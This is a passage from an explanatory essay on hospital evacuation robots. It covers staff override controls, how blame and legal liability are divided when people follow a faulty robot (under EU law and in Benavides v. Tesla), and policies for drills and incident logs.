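An evacuee may also know something useful, such as that the next door won't open. A second button, marked "way blocked", could make the robot stop sending people to that door until its sensors or a staff member had checked it. A prank would then cause a short delay or a longer route, but the robot would keep guiding people.

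Staff should be able to cancel the robot's directions completely, even if they aren't certain that it is faulty. Suppose again that a sound robot is right 98 percent of the time, a faulty one 40 percent, and the exit signs 85 percent. If people follow the signs instead of the robot, their chance of going the right way falls by 13 percentage points if the robot is sound and rises by 45 if it is faulty. Staff should therefore cancel the directions if they think there is more than a 13/(13 + 45), or 22 percent, chance that the robot is faulty. But if smoke hides the signs, staff should leave the directions on, because even a faulty robot is right more often than a person who is guessing.

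Staff also have to know how to use the controls. In March 2026, a video spread of a humanoid robot dancing wildly at a Haidilao hot-pot restaurant in Cupertino, California. The incident may be slightly older, as *Dancing humanoid robot loses control, knocks over tableware at Haidilao* (Ngo, 2026) dates it to a few weeks before 18 March. KTVU's *Dancing robot won't stop routine at Cupertino hot pot restaurant* reports that staff had to restrain the robot after it knocked items off a table. The Daily Beast (2026) describes three employees struggling with it while fumbling with a remote control.

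The robot was probably not faulty. ABC7 News' *Dancing robot restrained by staff at Cupertino restaurant after causing chaos* (2026) reports that, according to employees, one of them had accidentally selected a high-energy routine. Haidilao told NBC News that the robot had not malfunctioned and was close to the table at a guest's request, according to eWeek's *Dancing Robot Goes Haywire at California Restaurant, Sends Plates and Food Flying* (2026). The staff were right to try to stop it even if it was working as intended, because its arms were dangerous so close to diners.

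The American Bazaar speculates that the robot had a kill switch that the staff did not know how to operate. Nobody has confirmed this, but whatever controls the robot had, three people still had to drag it away from the tables. A hospital could avoid the same problem by having staff practice stopping a robot and cancelling its directions during every fire drill.

Replacing a robot's directions is riskier than cancelling them. When staff cancel the directions, people go back to signs whose weaknesses are already known, but new directions could send them anywhere. A remote operator is well placed to give new directions only if they have information that the robot lacks. An operator who relies on the robot's own map will repeat its mistake if the map shows the robot on the wrong floor. They need a separate view, such as the building's security cameras.

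Once the fire commander arrives, they should have the final say, including the power to overrule the monitor, because crews inside the building can report hazards that no sensor covers. Crews might also know that a detector is reacting to steam and that a corridor the monitor has rejected is safe. The controller at Überlingen contradicted TCAS without knowing what it had advised, so before the commander sends anyone down a rejected route, their screen should show which detector caused the rejection.

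Until the commander arrives, staff and remote operators may disagree. Any of them should be able to cancel a robot's directions, but only one person at a time should be able to set new ones. The hospital should decide who that is before there is a fire. Otherwise, a robot could point left on one person's orders while a nurse beside it tells everyone to go right.

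## Who is responsible when someone follows a failing machine?

Suppose a hospital holds a fire drill in March, and its evacuation robot leads staff to a stairwell door that security keeps locked. The facilities manager restarts the robot, watches it drive to a different exit, and keeps it in service. In June there is a real fire. A nurse tells a visitor to follow the robot, which leads the visitor to the same locked door. The visitor breathes in smoke on the way back, and it damages her lungs.

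How much blame each party deserves depends largely on what they knew, what they could control and what they could foresee.

| | Knew | Could control | Could foresee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maker | How the robot plans routes, but not that it failed the drill, unless the hospital reported it | The design, warnings and updates | That hospitals lock doors, and that people follow robots that make mistakes |
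| Hospital | That the robot failed the drill | Whether the robot stayed in service, and what staff heard about it | That it might repeat the mistake |
| Nurse | Perhaps nothing about the drill | What she told the visitor | Very little |
| Visitor | What the nurse said and what the corridor looked like | Whether to follow | Very little until she reached the door |

The visitor was probably right to follow the robot, but the hospital was wrong to let her. In the earlier worked example, someone who doesn't know about the failed drill should expect the robot to be right 92 percent of the time, compared with the 85 percent assumed for the fixed exit signs. The hospital does know about the drill, which makes the robot about 77 percent likely to be faulty, so it should expect the robot's next directions to be right only 53 percent of the time.

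The manager's test run didn't justify keeping the robot either. One successful run raises the 53 percent to 65 percent. Three successful runs in a row would raise it to 87 percent, just above the figure for the signs, if the runs were independent. But this robot's map showed a locked door as open, and a run to a different exit couldn't reveal that error.

The maker's share of the blame is harder to judge. If the hospital never reported the failed drill, the maker had no chance to correct this robot's map. But the maker could still have designed the robot so that staff had to confirm every exit each morning. If two other hospitals had already complained about locked doors, the maker would deserve much more of the blame.

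### Blaming the nearest person

The nurse had little to do with the failure, but she is the easiest person to blame. A corridor camera filmed her telling the visitor to follow the robot, while the decision to keep the robot in service is recorded somewhere in a maintenance file.

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) examines high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their press coverage. Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which a person is held responsible despite having had only limited control over the system. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, according to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, the airliner with the misleading stall warning.

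The hospital and the maker could both benefit from blaming the nurse. The hospital could then retrain her, the maker could keep selling the robot, and neither would have to explain why nobody corrected the map.

But the nearest person sometimes shares the blame. If the nurse had stood at the locked door in March and still sent the visitor after the robot in June, she would be partly responsible. So would a visitor who kept following the robot when she could see flames ahead and an open exit beside her.

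Businesses make a stronger version of this argument. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), written in support of Tesla, argues that a reasonably safe product does not become unsafe because the most reckless consumers can misuse it. If it did, the Chamber says, manufacturers would become insurers for every injury connected with their products and would stop developing new ones. Users who bore no responsibility would also have less reason to pay attention, even though they sometimes notice things that no designer could have anticipated.

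Users should keep some responsibility, but how much should depend on their opportunity to do better. A driver who uses the same car every day has months to learn its limits, while the visitor had a few seconds and an instruction from a nurse. Courts in England and many US states already make allowances for people who have to act in a sudden emergency.

### Would a printed warning be enough?

If a label on the robot reads "Guidance may be wrong. Check exit signs," the maker might argue that the visitor misused the robot by following it without checking the signs.

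Following an evacuation robot is hard to call misuse, since that is what the robot is for. Even if a court did call it misuse, the maker could hardly claim that it was unforeseeable. Researchers have reported since 2016 that people follow robots they have just watched fail, and this visitor had not even seen the robot fail.

A general warning given in advance seems to do little. The robot in Holbrook and colleagues' drone experiments gave one at the start, and most participants still deferred to it. *Knowledge Isn't Power* (Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues, 2025) argues that lifelike robots trigger social instincts that people may be unable to resist, however well informed they are. It also cites evidence that people comply more with a robot in the room than with a character on a screen.

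Their paper is a legal and ethical analysis that did not test warnings, and "unable" is probably too strong. In Okamura and Yamada's pothole task, a written message that appeared while people were choosing did change what they did. A label on a moving robot is a poor substitute, because the visitor would have to notice it in smoke. The maker should have to show that its warning reaches people while they can still act on it.

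The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues against liability for failing to warn of obvious risks, citing a news article on why most consumers ignore warning labels. If consumers do ignore labels, that is also a good reason not to let makers rely on them.

### What the visitor could claim in Europe

The recitals of the EU's new Product Liability Directive, which guide courts in interpreting it, state that a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. They also count some misuse as foreseeable use, such as when someone operating a machine loses concentration.

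The directive covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024). If the hospital's robot was already in use by then, the 1985 rules still apply, even if the fire happens years later.

Under the new directive, the visitor has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered harm and that the defect caused it. She doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When a product's purpose is to prevent harm, courts must also consider any failure to fulfil that purpose, which helps someone suing over an evacuation robot.

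Courts must presume a defect if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during foreseeable use. This presumption would help someone whose robot drove in circles or hit a wall. It might not help this visitor, because her robot moved smoothly to the locked door. She could instead ask the court to order the maker to disclose evidence, such as the robot's map and route records. If the maker refused, the court would have to presume the robot was defective.

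The hospital isn't liable under the directive just for using the robot. The visitor would have to sue the hospital under national law, usually for negligence. As the nurse's employer, the hospital would normally be liable for her mistakes. Only the visitor's own fault, not the hospital's carelessness, can reduce what the maker owes the visitor.

Suppose the visitor loses €300,000, and a court considers the hospital 60 percent responsible, the maker 30 percent and the visitor herself 10 percent. If the robot was defective, she could claim up to €270,000 from the maker alone. The maker could then try to recover the hospital's share under national law. This protects her if the hospital has no money, but the maker can then end up paying for the hospital's decision to ignore a failed drill.

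### What the AI Act requires

Compensation comes after the injury. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, is supposed to make injuries less likely.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that human overseers can understand the systems' limits and stay aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to disregard or reverse a system's output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or similar procedure.

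These requirements would help the hospital's staff more than its visitors, who aren't overseeing anything. Asking overseers to stay aware of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, much like a printed warning. If the hospital gives the nurse a stop button but doesn't tell her about the failed drill, she has responsibility without much control, which is how moral crumple zones form.

The Act doesn't list evacuation guides as high-risk by name. One entry covers critical infrastructure, which the law firm Addleshaw Goddard summarises as digital infrastructure, road traffic, and supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. Another covers AI that ranks emergency calls or dispatches responders, but neither entry covers leading people out of a building.

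A guide can also qualify because of the kind of product it is. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) set out two conditions, both of which must be met:

1. The AI is a safety component of a product covered by certain EU safety laws, or is itself such a product.
2. Those laws require an outside body to assess the product, or an equivalent check.

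The robot's route planner probably meets the first condition. AI counts as a safety component if its intended purpose is to prevent harm, or if its failure endangers people. A maker might avoid the purpose test by calling the robot a "visitor assistant", but the failure test would still apply if the robot led people through fires.

The other condition is less certain. The robot would count as machinery, and EU machinery law requires outside assessment only for a list of riskier products, including machines whose safety functions depend on machine learning with "self-evolving behaviour". A robot that keeps learning in the hospital fits this description fairly well, but a maker could argue that one whose model stops learning before sale does not. A planner that uses no machine learning would probably fall outside the category.

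An adaptive exit sign is even less likely to be classed as high-risk. If it has a wireless connection, it comes under radio-equipment law, which lets makers assess their products' electrical and physical safety themselves. A phone app may fall outside all of the listed product laws. The same wrong direction could therefore come from a high-risk system or an ordinary one, depending on whether a wheeled machine, a sign or an app gives it.

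The rules also take effect at different times. The European Union's Digital Omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postponed the high-risk requirements, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives the starting date of the new machinery law.

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| After 9 December 2026 | The new liability rules cover products entering the market or service |
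| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements start for listed uses, such as emergency dispatch |
| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk requirements start for AI in regulated products, with machinery following its own version |

The Omnibus also removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. The Commission must write equivalent requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. These must reflect the Act's rules on oversight, record-keeping, quality management, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. EUROGIP notes that their effectiveness will depend on what the Commission writes.

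The instructions to the Commission omit Article 26, which sets out the duties of organisations that use high-risk AI. Those organisations must assign oversight to competent, trained people who have the authority to do it. An organisation that has reason to think the system is dangerous must suspend its use and inform the maker. Organisations must also keep the system's logs for at least six months.

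Article 26 would have been the most useful part of the Act in the hospital's case, because the hospital knew about the locked door and the maker may not have. If the Commission doesn't fill the gap, the duty to withdraw a dangerous evacuation robot will come from national fire and workplace-safety law, which may differ between countries.

### A jury divides the blame

No court appears to have ruled on an evacuation robot, but in August 2025 a Miami jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* divided responsibility between a driver and the maker of his car's automation.

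Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that on 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV that Naibel Benavides Leon and Dillon Angulo were standing beside. Benavides died and Angulo was injured.

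The jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and McGee 67 percent. Tesla's share of the roughly $129 million in compensation was $42.6 million, with $19.5 million awarded to Benavides' estate and $23.1 million to Angulo. The jury also awarded $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter the defendant.

According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's brief, the plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, on roads like that one, used a camera to check that the driver was paying attention, and braked automatically for hazards outside its lane. They also argued that Tesla's warnings were inadequate.

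Juries don't publish their reasons, so we can't tell which of these persuaded the jurors. They also heard about public statements by Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, on what Autopilot could do. Tesla objected that this was unfair, but Judge Beth Bloom rejected the objection (Electrek, 2026). The statements were relevant because a company that encourages people to trust its machine has weaker grounds to complain when they do.

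Tesla's supporters have a reasonable answer to the claim about missing safeguards. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode some of the car's functions, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce says that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. Braking for objects beside the road could also have caused accidents if a car stopped suddenly for a hazard that wasn't there. The Chamber warns in its brief that makers will leave out safety features if adding some exposes them to lawsuits for not adding more.

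That concern is fair for evacuation robots too. If a robot would guide people better than a hospital's fixed signs, fear of liability shouldn't stop the hospital from buying one. But making the hospital pay for ignoring a failed drill encourages it to repair the robot rather than go without one.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, saying the evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. On 9 July, Florida's attorney general, joined by Alabama and Georgia, asked the court to overturn the verdict or reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The reduction would leave about $128 million in punitive damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) still listed the appeal as pending that summer.

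US product claims depend mostly on state law. Florida's courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. Under the second, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risk and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. Under the second test, the visitor's lawyers might need to show that it was feasible, when the maker built the robot, to have it check its exits.

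Damages are also divided differently. In Florida, Tesla owed only its own third of the compensation. Under the EU's new directive, a maker in Tesla's position could owe the full $129 million, because a driver's carelessness doesn't reduce the maker's liability to bystanders. But the directive covers only compensation, not the $200 million in punitive damages.

The visitor has a stronger case for being blameless than McGee did. He took his eyes off the road while driving, whereas she followed directions that a nurse told her to follow. One jury's verdict doesn't bind another, but it would be strange to assign her anything like 67 percent of the blame.

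### When people ignore a robot that works

Now suppose the hospital took the robot out of service in March. The maker corrected the robot's map, and the robot passed ten test runs on its route to every exit, including the route it had failed. In June, the same nurse remembers the locked door and tells the visitor to ignore the robot. The visitor follows the exit signs into smoke, although the robot's route was clear.

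The nurse had seen the robot fail and nobody had told her about the repair, so it was sensible for her to trust the signs instead. The hospital knew about the repair, and a short message to staff might have prevented the injury. The hospital is still most responsible, but this time for failing to restore trust in a repaired robot rather than for failing to withdraw a bad one.

The maker caused the original distrust, but a product claim against it would probably fail because the robot was not defective in June. The visitor may also never find out that the robot was right. Makers and hospitals will therefore be sued much more often when people follow faulty robots than when they ignore working ones.

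This could make staff too cautious. A hospital that worries only about lawsuits might tell them to have everyone follow the exit signs instead of any robot that has ever made a mistake. If the repaired robot chooses a safe route in 95 percent of fires and the signs in 85, that advice would put people on an unsafe route in 100 more fires out of every 1,000, though hardly anyone would sue over those fires.

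### Drills, logs and someone in charge

Several policies could have prevented one or both of these injuries, but each has a cost.

| Policy | What it would have changed at the hospital | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Withdraw a robot after a failed drill | The robot would not have been in the corridor until somebody fixed it | Sound robots sometimes fail drills too |
| Keep an incident log | The maker and the nurse could have learned about the fault and the repair | It could expose evacuees' movements, or become evidence in court |
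| Hold drills with deliberate faults | The nurse would have practised noticing and cancelling bad directions | Staff may learn to distrust a good robot |
| Name a person in charge | Someone would have had to decide whether the robot was safe to use | That person could become the scapegoat |

Withdrawing robots after failed drills is probably the best first step. Suppose a hospital has 30 robots, three of them faulty, and tests each one four times a year. With the failure rates from the worked example, it would withdraw nearly all of the faulty robots within the year. It would also withdraw about two of the 27 sound ones, but losing those for a few days is a minor drawback.

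However, managers would have a reason to set easy tests or to describe a failure as a delay. Someone who doesn't manage the robots should choose the test routes and decide whether each robot passes. A robot should repeat the route it failed before it returns to service, because a successful run on another route may miss the fault.

A log would help establish who knew what. It should include the robot's position, its chosen route, the age of its map, any warnings, and every time a person overruled the robot. It doesn't need to record faces. The Machinery Regulation already requires some self-learning machines to record data about their safety decisions and keep it for a year, but only so that authorities can check compliance. A nurse starting a shift needs something simpler, such as a line on the staff noticeboard saying that the robot failed in March and passed its tests in April.

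Hospitals may hesitate to record near misses because an injured person's lawyer could later read the records. Aviation deals with this partly through confidential reporting, which encourages crews to describe mistakes before they cause an accident. A similar system for robots could protect staff who report problems, but it should not let the hospital hide what it knew from an injured visitor.

Drills with deliberate faults test the staff more than the robot. An instructor could send the robot towards a dead end and see whether anyone notices, cancels its directions and shows people another way out. Most drills should still use a working robot, because staff will learn to ignore one that fails every time. Ignoring the robot is how the visitor got hurt in the second version of the story.

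Naming a person in charge is the least expensive of these policies and the easiest to get wrong. The facilities manager was arguably in charge already. If the named person can't withdraw a robot immediately, the hospital has only settled who will be blamed. That person needs access to the drill results and the power to withdraw a robot without asking anyone whose budget depends on keeping it.

### How realistic should a drill be?

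If people in a realistic drill know that the robot will fail, they may watch it more carefully than they would in a fire. But without that warning, they can't agree to the deception, and they may panic, fall on the stairs or leave a patient alone. Research on robot-guided evacuation raises many of the same problems, and Wagner argued in a 2021 paper that it demands close attention to ethics.

A hospital's own drill may get less scrutiny than a university experiment. US federal rules on human research cover work designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge, so a drill meant only to train staff could use the same smoke and deception as an experiment without an ethics board reviewing it. The hospital should still have someone independent review the drill.

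Staff could agree in general terms to occasional drills with hidden faults, without knowing the dates. The hospital should leave patients and visitors out, make sure every wrong route leads somewhere safe, and have an observer who can stop the drill at once. It should also tell everyone the same day what happened, or they may wonder whether the next real alarm is another test.

These precautions make a drill less realistic, and some scenarios will still be too dangerous to stage. Instructors can run those scenarios in virtual reality and use drills in the real corridor to check that staff can find the right control and know where to send people next.
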